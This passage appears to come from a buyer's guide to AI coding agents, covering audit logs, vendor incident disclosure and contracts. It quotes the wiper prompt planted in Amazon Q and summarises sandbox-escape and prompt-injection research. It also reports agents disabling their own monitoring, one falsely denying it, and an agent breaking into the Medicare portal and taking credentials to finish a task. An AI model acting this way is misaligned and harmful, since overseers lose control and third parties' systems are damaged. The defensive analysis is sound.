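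Cowork can also drop events silently. According to the Cowork version of Anthropic's *Monitoring*, this happens if a company restricts network access and forgets to allow its own log collector. An empty log could therefore mean either that nobody used the product or that the events never arrived.

### Codex and Copilot cloud agent

The details below come from OpenAI's and GitHub's documentation as of early 2026. Both products change quickly, so a buyer should confirm each detail during a pilot.

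Like Claude Code, Codex saves session transcripts on the developer's machine and can send telemetry, which is off by default and omits the text of prompts unless the customer includes it. Unlike Claude Code's events, Codex's telemetry also recorded the approval policy and sandbox settings at the start of each session, so a reviewer could see which limits applied without searching through old configuration files.

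Codex's telemetry also recorded whether an approval came from the user or from configuration. OpenAI has since added Auto-review, and a buyer should ask how the telemetry records its decisions. OpenAI offers a compliance interface to ChatGPT Enterprise customers. The buyer should ask whether it returns local Codex sessions, whether that includes sessions that use an API key, and how long OpenAI keeps them.

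Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub's machines, so its main record is a session log that GitHub keeps. GitHub also names Copilot as the author of the agent's commits and the person who started the task as co-author. This makes its work easier to identify than work by Claude Code or Codex on a laptop, where the agent normally pushes with the developer's own login.

GitHub's audit log kept most events for 180 days but kept git events, such as pushes, for only seven. A company that discovered a suspicious push two weeks later would have a record of it only if it had already exported the log. The audit log also did not record prompts that developers sent to Copilot from their own machines.

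### Who deleted the branch?

An investigator could work backwards from the missing branch if Priya was using Claude Code on her laptop and the company had turned on the Compliance API and telemetry that included commands and prompts.

1. **Check GitHub's record.** The repository's activity page lists deleted branches and the account behind each deletion. It shows that Priya's account deleted this one at 16:42. The agent uses her login, so this doesn't establish whether she or the agent did it.
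2. **Find the command.** Search the telemetry for commands in Priya's sessions at about 16:42. If the deletion command is there, the agent ran it. If it isn't, Priya may have deleted the branch by hand, or a script that the agent started may have done it.
3. **Find the approver.** The command and the permission decision share an identifier. The value `user_temporary` would mean that Priya approved it herself, while `config` would leave several possibilities.
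4. **Find the request.** The prompt identifier leads to "Tidy up the old branches".
5. **Read what the agent read.** The transcript shows that it listed every branch and treated any without a commit in the past ten days as old. There were no hidden instructions, so this was an overeager agent and a vague request.
6. **Record the versions.** The telemetry supplies the model and product version, and the company's own files supply the permission rules.

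The investigator can also rule out a git command in an Anthropic-hosted cloud session as the cause, because a proxy between the session and GitHub rejects branch deletions. Copilot cloud agent can push to only one branch, so it shouldn't have been able to delete a colleague's branch.

The table shows how much each product's records would cover if the company had turned on every available logging option. For Copilot, it covers a hypothetical case in which the agent deleted its own branch.

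| Question | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did Priya ask for? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the issue or the session log |
| What had the agent read? | Mostly; the Compliance API leaves out images and shortens long text | Yes, if the local transcript still exists | Partly, from the session log |
| What exact command did it run? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the session log |
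| Who approved the command? | Shows whether a person did, but may not separate a rule from the classifier | Shows whether a person did; ask about Auto-review | Nobody approves individual commands |
| Whose credential did it use? | GitHub shows Priya's account | GitHub shows Priya's account | GitHub shows Copilot's |
| Did the deletion succeed? | Yes, and GitHub can confirm it | Yes, and GitHub can confirm it | Yes, and GitHub can confirm it |
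| Which model and settings applied? | Model and product version, but not the permission rules | Model, version, approval policy and sandbox settings | Ask GitHub |

With Claude Code's default settings, the investigation would be much shorter because the company would have no telemetry and no copy it could retrieve from Anthropic. Every step after the first would depend on a file on Priya's laptop, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days.

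### Completeness and integrity

A log is complete if it contains every field for every action. It has integrity if nobody can change or remove an entry unnoticed. The local transcript is the most complete of Claude Code's records, but it has the least integrity because the agent runs under the same user account that owns the file.

Anthropic says that, from version 2.1.205, auto mode blocks the agent by default from writing to session transcripts, either directly or through a shell command. This makes it harder for an agent to alter the record of its actions, for instance after making a mistake or when following instructions on a web page.

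But the block depends on the classifier, which makes errors, and it doesn't apply in modes that don't use the classifier. It also doesn't stop the developer, or another program running under the developer's account, from editing or deleting the file. If somebody loses or wipes the laptop, the transcript is gone.

An agent's own account of its actions, including a report that it has finished a task, can't substitute for missing log records. OpenAI disclosed two October 2026 cases in which agents weakened its internal monitoring, and one agent falsely denied having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

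The company therefore needs a copy that neither the agent nor the developer can reach. Telemetry can provide one, because each event leaves the laptop within about five seconds and later changes to the transcript don't affect it. This depends on several details:

- **Lock the export as well as the destination.** Managed settings can fix the address that events go to. Unless administrators also fix the setting that selects the exporter, a developer's own configuration can turn the events off.
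- **Limit the collector's credential.** Claude Code needs a credential to send events, and it may be readable on the laptop. It should permit adding entries but not changing or deleting them.
- **Watch for silence.** Claude Code numbers its events in order while the program runs, so a missing number suggests a lost event. Events lost at the end of a run leave no gap, so the company should also set an alert for active developers whose logs stop.

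The Compliance API gives the company a second copy of the transcripts, which developers can't edit. But Anthropic holds that copy, so after an incident caused by Claude Code, the evidence would be with the company that made the product. A customer can reduce this dependence by regularly downloading the transcripts, and the contract should guarantee access to them. Companies that build their own agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK can also mirror each transcript to storage they control.

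A buyer can test this in a few minutes by running a harmless command on a test machine, deleting the local transcript and checking that the central copy still contains the command.

### What logging costs in secrets and personal data

The records that would solve Priya's case also contain a lot that the company may not want to keep. Anthropic warns that Claude Code stores transcripts unencrypted, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. If the agent reads a password file or a command prints a token, the secret goes into the transcript.

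Transcripts create a risk similar to the one at PocketOS, where the agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file. Auto mode blocks the agent from writing to transcripts but not from reading them. Another agent could therefore read a token from an old session weeks later, even if the developer has deleted the original file. An inventory of credentials should include the transcript folder, and a company could shorten the 30-day retention once it has a safer copy of the transcripts elsewhere.

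Central copies have the same contents, and more people can access them. Anthropic doesn't mask credentials or personal data in the transcripts it returns. If an agent looked up a customer's record to investigate a wrong invoice, the customer's details could stay in the transcript for six years. The session endpoints are read-only, so a reviewer can't use them to remove a password found in a transcript. The safe response is to replace the password at once.

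Logs that contain full prompts also show what developers didn't understand, how often they made mistakes and what they typed by accident. A company should tell its developers what it records and limit who can read it. If developers fear that managers will use the transcripts to rank them, some may move to personal accounts, which the company can't see.

A reasonable compromise is to treat the fields differently. The command, approver, result and versions are the most useful for finding out what happened, and they contain less personal data than full conversations. A company should record them for every session and keep them for about a year. Commands can still contain passwords, so the log collector should remove anything that looks like one before storing the event.

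Prompts and tool results are more sensitive, but without them nobody could tell whether the agent misinterpreted Priya's request or followed an attacker's instructions. A company should keep them for a shorter time, perhaps 90 days, and open them only for a specific investigation. A company whose agents can't reach anything important could reasonably leave these two fields out of the central log.

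Anthropic's custom retention period applies to the whole organisation and can't be shorter than 30 days. It covers ordinary chats as well as Claude Code transcripts, so a period chosen to limit the transcripts will also delete chats. A company that shortens the period and later lengthens it can't recover what has already expired. It should choose the period before the rollout and export anything it must keep for longer.

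### Questions about logs

| Question | Evidence to request | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| For a single command, can we see the request, the content the agent had read, the exact command, the credential and the result? | The exported records of a test task that deletes a test branch | "We provide comprehensive audit logs." |
| Do the logs distinguish approval by a person, a rule and a classifier? | Three test actions, one approved each way, and the log entry for each | "We log every permission decision." |
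| Which sessions are missing from each log, by plan, interface, sign-in method and hosting? | A written list of exclusions, and a test session of each type we plan to use | "All activity is logged for compliance." |
| Who can change, delete or switch off the records? | An attempt to stop the export from a developer's account, and a central copy that survives deletion of the local one | "The agent can't edit its own logs." |
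| What secrets and personal data do the logs collect, and can we remove them? | The log of a session that printed a dummy password, the retention settings, and a demonstration of deletion | "Our logs are encrypted." |

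## The compromised Amazon Q extension: how vendors handle faults in their own product

The permission modes, sandboxes and logs described so far are part of the vendor's product, so they protect a customer only if that product is sound. In July 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a version of its coding assistant that contained an outsider's instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources. The instruction failed to run. AWS released a clean version within 32 hours but took almost five more days to tell customers.

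### Six days from release to public notice

The Amazon Q Developer extension is an add-on for Microsoft's code editor VS Code. The first public report of the compromise, 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, quotes the planted text, an instruction for an AI agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state". The hacker told 404 Media they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater".

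The planted code would have passed this text to Amazon Q's command-line agent with the approval prompts switched off, so the developer's chosen permission mode would have made no difference. The dates below come mostly from Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, which draws on public records of the extension's repository.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
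| 13 July | The outsider's code enters the repository |
| 17 July, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 with the code in it |
| 18 July, 23:21 | AWS removes the code from the repository |
| 19 July, 03:58 | AWS releases a clean version, 1.85.0 |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes its story |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes a security bulletin |
| 26 July, 01:00 | AWS updates the bulletin and confirms that customers received the code |

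AWS's bulletin gives no date for the discovery, but AWS had presumably found the code by 18 July, when it removed it. *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) dates the first warnings to 23 July and the clean release to 24 July, but the repository records contradict this. It is also unclear when AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 from Microsoft's extension marketplace, though that version was gone by 23 July.

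Many reports mention nearly a million installations. That figure comes from the marketplace page, which showed more than 964,000 installations since the extension first appeared, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). It isn't the number of people who received version 1.84.0, which was the newest version for about 31 hours. AWS's bulletin didn't include how many people received that version.

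AWS says the code did no harm because it contained a syntax error, a mistake in how it was written. Some users reported that the code had run. Both accounts can be true. According to the public vulnerability record, reproduced in stack.watch's *Amazon Q Developer VS Code Extension Code Injection in v1.84.0* (2025), the code started when the extension did, but the error stopped it from calling the command-line agent. The hacker claims to have introduced the error on purpose.

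### What AWS told its customers

A customer using a compromised extension needs to know which versions are affected, remove the bad version from every machine, check for damage and learn what went wrong. AWS eventually did well at identifying the affected versions and explaining what went wrong.

**Affected versions.** AWS's first bulletin named version 1.84 but called the code change "attempted" and said it had not affected end users. A customer could easily have concluded that the attack had failed before the release. Two days later, AWS confirmed in the updated *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that it had distributed the malicious code. The update included a hash that identifies the exact version 1.84.0 file and a CVE number, the public identifier that security scanners use to recognise a known flaw. The full CVE record followed on 30 July,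 eleven days after the clean release.

AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 from distribution to prevent new installations, but existing copies remained installed. In its updated bulletin, AWS tells customers to stop using every copy, including modified versions, and explains how to update manually. VS Code can update extensions automatically, but according to an answer on AWS re:Post, the company's support forum, an update may have to wait for a restart or the next scheduled check. AWS used less urgent language in its press statement than in the bulletin, describing the update as "an added precaution".

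AWS gave customers no files or log entries to check for signs of harm, presumably because it thought code that couldn't run would have left no traces. But AWS could have named the file on the user's machine where the planted text instructed the agent to list its deletions. A cautious customer could also have searched its cloud account's activity log for deletions since 17 July.

AWS published the cause of the compromise on 25 July, Pacific time, in a companion bulletin that also thanked the researchers who had reported the underlying weakness. This was reasonably quick, about a week after the fix. In The Stack, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, listed what AWS had still not explained, including how long its repositories had been exposed and what else the attacker could have changed. The Stack also reported that AWS appeared to be deleting public records of the attacker's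 activity, which would make it harder for outsiders to answer those questions.

The strongest criticism was that AWS did not disclose the problem in the days before 23 July. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, complained that AWS had pulled the bad version without an advisory, a CVE or a changelog note. AWS published its bulletin on the evening of 23 July, after his article and about eleven hours after 404 Media's. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* pointed out that an earlier advisory would have let customers check their computers at once, and that AWS had given no on-the-record reason for the delay.

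AWS replied that security was its top priority, that it had "quickly mitigated" the attempt and that it had confirmed no customer resources were affected. It repeated the last point to Fortune in December. AWS did not address the timing in its reply.

Quinn also doubted that AWS could know nobody had been harmed, since it couldn't inspect its customers' machines. This was a fair objection when he wrote it, but AWS could largely settle the question by reading the code, because a syntax error that kept the code from calling the agent would have done so on every machine. Customers didn't learn this until the updated bulletin. If the code had worked, they would have spent those days not knowing to look for missing data.

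### Checking a release before developers install it

Version 1.84.0 came from AWS, so the usual advice to install extensions only from a known publisher and verify that they are genuine wouldn't have helped. The fault was in AWS's release process, which automatically included planted code that had sat in a public repository for four days.

Matt Moore of the software security company Chainguard told The Stack that stricter rules on who could change the main code and a requirement for signed changes might have prevented the attack. Three people reviewed the change that removed the malicious code, which shows that AWS was able to review changes more closely. Zenity Labs found that this level of review was not normal for the repository. A buyer should ask for it before a release as well as after an incident.

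The customer can also wait before installing new versions. A company that held every new version of the extension for three days would never have installed 1.84.0, because its replacement came out within 32 hours. But the same delay would apply to security fixes. A sensible compromise is to hold routine releases for a few days while a small group of developers tries them, and to install a release at once if the vendor marks it as a security fix. This only works if the vendor marks its security fixes, and AWS didn't announce 1.85.0 as one until 23 July.

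Whichever policy it chooses, the company needs a list of the extension versions on its developers' machines. Without one, however good the advisory is, the company has to ask each developer which version they have.

AWS's later record is mixed. It fixed two sets of prompt injection faults in Amazon Q and Kiro, its newer coding agent, on 29 July and 1 August 2025. But it did not publish its bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), until 7 October, after a researcher had publicly described the faults.

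Researchers at the security company Wiz then reported a separate weakness that could have let outsiders change the code in four other AWS repositories. The Hacker News (2026) dates the report to 25 August 2025, a month after the Amazon Q incident, and the fix to September. AWS disclosed the weakness publicly in January in a bulletin, *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), which it rated "Informational". The low rating makes some sense if customers had nothing to install, but the weakness would matter to a buyer judging AWS's release process.

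By June 2026, AWS was publishing the details a customer needs. Its bulletin on the Amazon Q plugins, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), gives CVE numbers and the version that fixes the problem.

AWS says on its product page that it will end support for the Amazon Q plugins on 30 April 2027, and it recommends Kiro instead. A company considering the plugins now shouldn't count on security fixes after that date.

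### When the vendor says it isn't a vulnerability

AWS never disputed that malicious code in its own release was a security problem. But when a researcher shows that an agent can get past one of its limits, some vendors issue a fix and a CVE, while others reply that the limit was never a security boundary.

| Report | Vendor's decision | What customers received |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's sandbox, July 2026 | A vulnerability | A CVE and a fix in version 3.0.0 |
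| OpenAI's Codex CLI, July 2026 | A fault that earned the researchers a payment | A fix in version 0.95.0, with the CVE number still pending |
| Google's Antigravity, July 2026 | Two valid vulnerabilities, at reduced severity | No patch when the findings became public |
| Claude Code's auto mode, August 2026 | Outside what auto mode promises | No fix issued for the report |
| GitHub's Copilot CLI, October 2026 | Not a vulnerability | Advice from the researchers and the press |

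Pillar Security's July findings showed that several coding agents could cause commands to run outside their sandboxes. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Cursor and OpenAI fixed the faults in their products. Techzine gives the details of OpenAI's fix and reports that another fault, which affected Cursor, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, can no longer be exploited.

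Google accepted both findings about Antigravity, its coding tool, as valid and praised one of the reports, but lowered their severity ratings because it considered the flaws hard to exploit. Pillar replied that an attacker needs only a developer who trusts a malicious repository, an everyday risk for people who use these tools. Both points are reasonable, because Google was judging how likely an attack is across all its users, while a company whose developers often open strangers' code faces a higher risk than average.

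The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could run code on a developer's machine while Claude Code's auto mode was on. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (2026) gives Anthropic's reasons for closing his report as "Informative". Anthropic considers auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and doesn't expect the classifier to catch an attack whose steps each look harmless. It regards operating system isolation and limits on network access as the real boundary.

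This is consistent with Anthropic's documentation and more useful to a buyer than an exaggerated promise. Rehberger objects that Anthropic had also publicised the Trajectory Labs test, in which no attack succeeded. A customer who had seen only that result would probably have expected more protection than Anthropic was willing to commit to.

Anthropic did tighten auto mode about a week later. A release on 1 September reduced what the classifier may approve and added a prompt before the agent first reads files outside its working folders. Anthropic didn't state in the release notes whether either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack, so customers would have had to test for themselves whether they were still exposed.

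In October, researchers at Adversa AI showed that a malicious web page could lead Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, to send a developer's secrets to an attacker. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) reports that GitHub did not treat this as a vulnerability because the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. GitHub's reasoning has some merit, since no vendor can make every web page safe to read. But programmers read web pages as an ordinary part of their work, and few would think of it as accepting a security risk.

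The attack's success also depended on the model. One model followed the hidden instructions in half of the attempts and two others refused. With automatic model selection, the user doesn't choose the model or see which one is running. Two developers with the same version of Copilot CLI could therefore face different risks, and a scan of version numbers wouldn't show the difference.

GitHub does accept some reports about the same product. In March 2026, it fixed a fault that let commands get past one of Copilot CLI's safety checks, and the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-29783 Detail* lists the affected and fixed versions. GitHub may have accepted this report because a check it had built returned the wrong result, whereas in October it held the user responsible for the content.

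Vendors also differ on which faults they treat as vulnerabilities. One of the two Amazon Q faults from June 2026 can harm only a user who has opened a malicious project and marked it as trusted, yet AWS gave it a CVE. Microsoft took the opposite view of a Copilot Chat report in October 2025. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, Microsoft replied that the behaviour matched the intended design of workspace trust, the editor's feature for marking a project as safe. A buyer therefore can't compare two products by counting their CVEs, because the vendor with more CVEs may simply report more of its faults.

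### Why the label matters to a buyer

Many companies count their patch deadlines from the date a CVE appears. If the vendor decides that a failure isn't a vulnerability, there may be no CVE for a scanner to find, no advisory, no deadline for a fix and no notice to customers. Developers remain just as exposed, but nothing prompts the security team to act.

Vendors may also accept a vulnerability report without notifying users. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues found that agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub could leak secrets when they ran in a project's automated workflows. All three companies paid rewards for the reports, ranging from $100 to $1,337, but none published an advisory or a CVE. Anthropic rated the fault in its agent 9.4, in the critical range, and added a warning to its documentation. Guan said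 he knew that some users were locked to a vulnerable version and might never find out.

To depend less on the vendor's labels, a buyer can ask which features the vendor treats as security boundaries, and treat the others like written rules when estimating the blast radius. It can also count its patch deadline from the first credible public report instead of waiting for a CVE. For Amazon Q, that report came on 23 July, a week before the full CVE record. Neither step would have helped between 19 and 23 July, when AWS had a clean version available but had told nobody why they needed it. For that period, customers would have needed a commitment from AWS to notify them.

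### Questions about releases and advisories

| Question | Evidence to request | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| What stops a change that nobody approved from going into an official release? | The approval rules for releases, and a record of the build system refusing an unapproved test change | "All our code goes through peer review." |
| How can we tell which version each developer has, and block a bad one? | A published hash for each release, and a demonstration of blocking one version on a developer's machine | "The extension updates automatically." |
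| Which features do you treat as security boundaries, and will you tell us when one of the others fails? | A written list, and recent reports that you closed without a fix, with your reasons | "We take every report seriously." |
| How long do you take to fix a fault, and how soon afterwards do you tell customers? | The dates of the report, the fix and the advisory for each security fault in the past year | "We follow responsible disclosure." |
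| If you ship a malicious release, how can we check whether it harmed us? | A past advisory that lists files, log entries or network addresses to look for | "No customer resources were impacted." |

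## The Medicare portal breach and vendor contracts: notice, service levels and remedies

A customer who wants prompt notice of an incident has to have it written into the contract beforehand. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified Services Australia 83 days later. None of the published accounts mentions a contract that required earlier notice.

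### What the agent did and when OpenAI told the government

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces most of OpenAI's explanation. The model's task was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, and OpenAI expected it to use published statistics. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it got into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote its own files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

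The dates below, in Australian Eastern Standard Time, come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| July | OpenAI starts reviewing old training runs after its agents breach Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
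| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the Medicare incident |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email during a daily sweep |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |
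| By 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

Three other agencies were affected. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that OpenAI notified the Victorian health department on 10 September, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. OpenAI's review had identified the activity at all four agencies in mid-August. The institute may have been notified last because the agents failed to get past its access controls and apparently downloaded only public material.

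OpenAI also wrote in its first email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its September statement it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Unless OpenAI had corrected this privately, the agency's staff could have believed for 18 days that they didn't need to replace any passwords.

Albanese complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal the incident, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that he later called it "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor.

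OpenAI apologises in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), concedes that it should have handled its response better and describes the breach as "a new kind of cyber incident". White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to members of parliament on 6 October. The breach's novelty is a weak excuse for the 29 days between documenting it and sending an email, because security teams routinely warn other organisations about holes in their servers, though it might explain why OpenAI had no procedure ready.

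The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate", though it describes the company's later engagement as constructive. It also finds that the government's incident processes work well for malicious attacks but were not designed for a case like this one.

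### Whether any contract applied

OpenAI describes the breach as part of an internal training run. Services Australia had not deployed the agent and was not the customer for the task, so it was a third party harmed by another organisation's agent. Even if another part of the Australian government had bought ChatGPT, a standard contract would probably not have covered the breach.

A vendor's other customers might reasonably want to know that its agents had broken into outside systems, but an ordinary contract would not have entitled them to notice either, because it promises notice only about the customer's own data.

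A *notice period* is the time a vendor has to tell a customer about an incident, counted from a specified event. The choice of that event can matter more than the number of hours. The table applies several possible notice clauses to the dates in the Medicare case.

| Clause | Latest date for notice | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours after the incident | 22 June | OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach yet |
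| 72 hours after the vendor becomes aware of it | 15 August | The vendor may dispute when it became aware |
| 72 hours after the vendor completes its investigation | Unknown | The vendor decides when the investigation ends |
| Without undue delay | No fixed date | The two sides can argue about what was reasonable |

The second clause is the best of the four. It would have brought the notice forward by at least 26 days, but would not have helped with the first 54, when nobody at OpenAI had found the incident. The company found it only because a different breach prompted a search through billions of runs. A buyer therefore also needs to ask how the vendor looks for harmful actions by its agents, and needs its own logs of the agents it runs.

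Where a vendor sends notice also matters. Services Australia has a 24-hour security operations centre, but OpenAI's email sat for about 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. A contract can prevent this by naming a security contact and a telephone number.

The Australian government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. It has also announced a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly", and expects to introduce legislation in 2027. These rules would require companies to notify the government, so a private customer would still need a notice clause in its own contract.

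### What the standard contracts cover

A buyer of a coding agent usually agrees to several documents. The commercial terms set the price, the limits on liability and the indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses from certain claims. A data processing agreement covers personal data the vendor handles for the customer. A service-level agreement, or SLA, usually promises a level of availability.

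The table below compares the standard terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub as they generally stood in 2025. Vendors revise these terms, and large customers negotiate their own, so the last column lists what to look for in the current version.

| Term | General position in 2025 | What to look for now |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | A security breach affecting data the vendor handles for the customer | Whether it covers source code and credentials as well as personal data |
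| Notice period | Without undue delay after the vendor becomes aware | An outer limit in hours, and what counts as awareness |
| Investigation | Information to help the customer meet its data protection duties | A duty to preserve session records and share the cause |
| Availability | GitHub promised enterprise customers 99.9% per quarter; at Anthropic and OpenAI it depended on the plan | Whether the promise covers the coding agent itself |
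| Support response | Depended on the plan; GitHub's premium support promised a first reply to urgent requests in 30 minutes | Weekend cover, and who decides what is urgent |
| Limit on liability | Roughly the fees paid in the previous 12 months, with indirect losses excluded | A higher limit for data breaches or failed controls |
| Vendor's indemnity | Claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property | Any cover for damage caused by an agent's actions |

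Cursor needs a new review because it became Grok Build in November. Buyers should first find out which company will sign the contract and whether the old data processing agreement still applies, and existing customers should do the same before renewing.

The liability limit often determines how much a customer can recover under the contract. Suppose a company pays $60,000 a year for a coding agent and loses $500,000 after an incident. Even if the vendor is at fault, the company might recover at most $60,000 if liability is capped at one year's fees. If most of the loss is missed sales, an exclusion for indirect losses could reduce that to very little. Some countries don't let a supplier exclude liability for serious misconduct, so a lawyer needs to check how the limit works under the contract's governing law.

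Customers also commonly indemnify the vendor against claims arising from the customer's data or from use that breaks the vendor's rules. If an agent harms a third party, the vendor may argue that the customer's instructions or credentials caused the harm and ask the customer to pay.

### Three incidents under the same terms

The standard terms give very different results for three incidents that a security team would consider equally serious. In the first, an attacker steals the customer's data from the vendor. In the second, the agent deletes the customer's database using the customer's own credential, as happened at PocketOS. In the third, an agent the customer is running damages somebody else's system.

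| | Data stolen from the vendor | Customer's database deleted | Third party's system damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an incident under the data processing agreement? | Yes, if the stolen data falls within the definition | Probably not | Not unless it also exposes data the vendor handles for the customer |
| Must the vendor notify the customer? | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Does the customer get an uptime credit? | Only if the service also goes down | No | No |
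| Does the vendor's usual indemnity apply? | No | No | No, unless the claim concerns intellectual property |
| Who is likely to bear the loss? | The vendor, up to the limit, and the customer beyond it | The customer | Whoever the third party can hold responsible, possibly the customer |

The documents were written for thefts like this one, but their definition of an incident can still leave a gap. Coding agents mostly handle source code, which may contain no personal data. If the agreement defines an incident as a breach of personal data, a vendor could lose a customer's entire codebase without triggering the incident clause. The commercial terms may contain a separate confidentiality duty, but such duties don't always include a deadline for notice.

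The deletion also falls outside the vendor's definition, because nobody broke into the vendor's systems and the database was with the customer's hosting provider. The customer could argue that the agent was processing personal data on its behalf when it deleted the records. That argument is stronger if the agent ran in the vendor's cloud and had read the records first. The vendor would reply that it supplied a tool and that the customer supplied the credential. Under the standard terms, the vendor would probably win this dispute.

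In the third case, the injured party has no contract with either company and would have to rely on general law, such as negligence. It would probably first make a claim against the company whose agent or login appears in its records. The Medicare breach was simpler in this respect because OpenAI both developed and ran the agent. When a customer runs the agent, each company will want the other to be held responsible, and the logs become the main evidence.

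### Four promises that vendors call an SLA

Sales staff may use "SLA" for any promise with a number in it. Four such promises are common, and a vendor can keep three of them but break, or never make, the one the customer needs.

| Promise | What the vendor commits to | When the clock starts | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | The service works for a stated share of the month or quarter | When the service fails by the contract's definition | A credit on the bill |
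| Support response | A person replies within a stated time | When the customer opens a request | Often none |
| Incident notice | The vendor tells the customer about an incident | When the vendor becomes aware of it | A claim for breach of contract, up to the limit |
| Repair time | The vendor fixes the fault or restores the data | When the vendor confirms the fault, or when the customer reports it | Depends on the contract, if it includes this promise at all |

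A promise of 99.9% availability allows about 130 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter. Under GitHub's 2025 terms, a customer could claim a 10% credit if availability fell below 99.9% and 25% if it fell below 99%. On a quarterly bill of $15,000, those credits are worth $1,500 and $3,750. They give GitHub a modest reason to keep the service running but won't compensate a company for a lost week of work.

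A vendor can meet an availability promise even if its agent deletes a database. If the vendor's servers answered every request, availability for the quarter could still be 100%.

Support response times are also easy to misread. A vendor meets a 30-minute response commitment once an engineer writes back to say they are looking into the problem. That is useful at 2 am on a Sunday, but it doesn't commit the vendor to restoring the data by any particular time. As PocketOS found, reaching someone who can start a recovery may take much longer than the recovery itself.

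Vendors are reluctant to promise repair times because they can't predict how long a fault will take to fix. Customers can more realistically ask for a workaround within a fixed time, such as a setting that disables the faulty feature. The company that stores the data can reasonably promise a recovery time for lost data because it can rehearse the restore.

### When the buyer's legal deadlines start

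An incident can also start legal deadlines for the customer. Four European Union laws are the most likely to apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. The NIS2 directive covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and digital infrastructure. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of hardware and software, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026.

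The table gives the periods in these laws as the EU originally adopted them, including DORA's detailed reporting rules.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadlines | Who else must learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation that decides how to use the data reports to its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach | The people affected, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
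| NIS2 | A covered organisation reports a significant incident to its national authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours and a fuller notice in 72 hours, both from awareness; a final report one month after the fuller notice | Users of its services, where appropriate |
| DORA | A financial firm reports a major incident to its financial supervisor | First notice 4 hours after classifying it as major and normally within 24 hours of awareness; an update 72 hours after the first notice; a final report one month after the update | Clients whose financial interests are affected |
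| Cyber Resilience Act | A manufacturer reports an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident to the national response team and the EU's cyber security agency | Early warning in 24 hours and a fuller notice in 72 hours, both from awareness; a final report 14 days after a fix for a vulnerability, or one month after the fuller notice for an incident | Affected users of the product |

Two of these deadlines may differ in practice. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR period to 96 hours and limiting reports to breaches likely to cause a high risk. A company should check whether that change is in force before it writes a GDPR deadline into a procedure. NIS2 is a directive that each EU country puts into its own law, so a company has to follow the national version.

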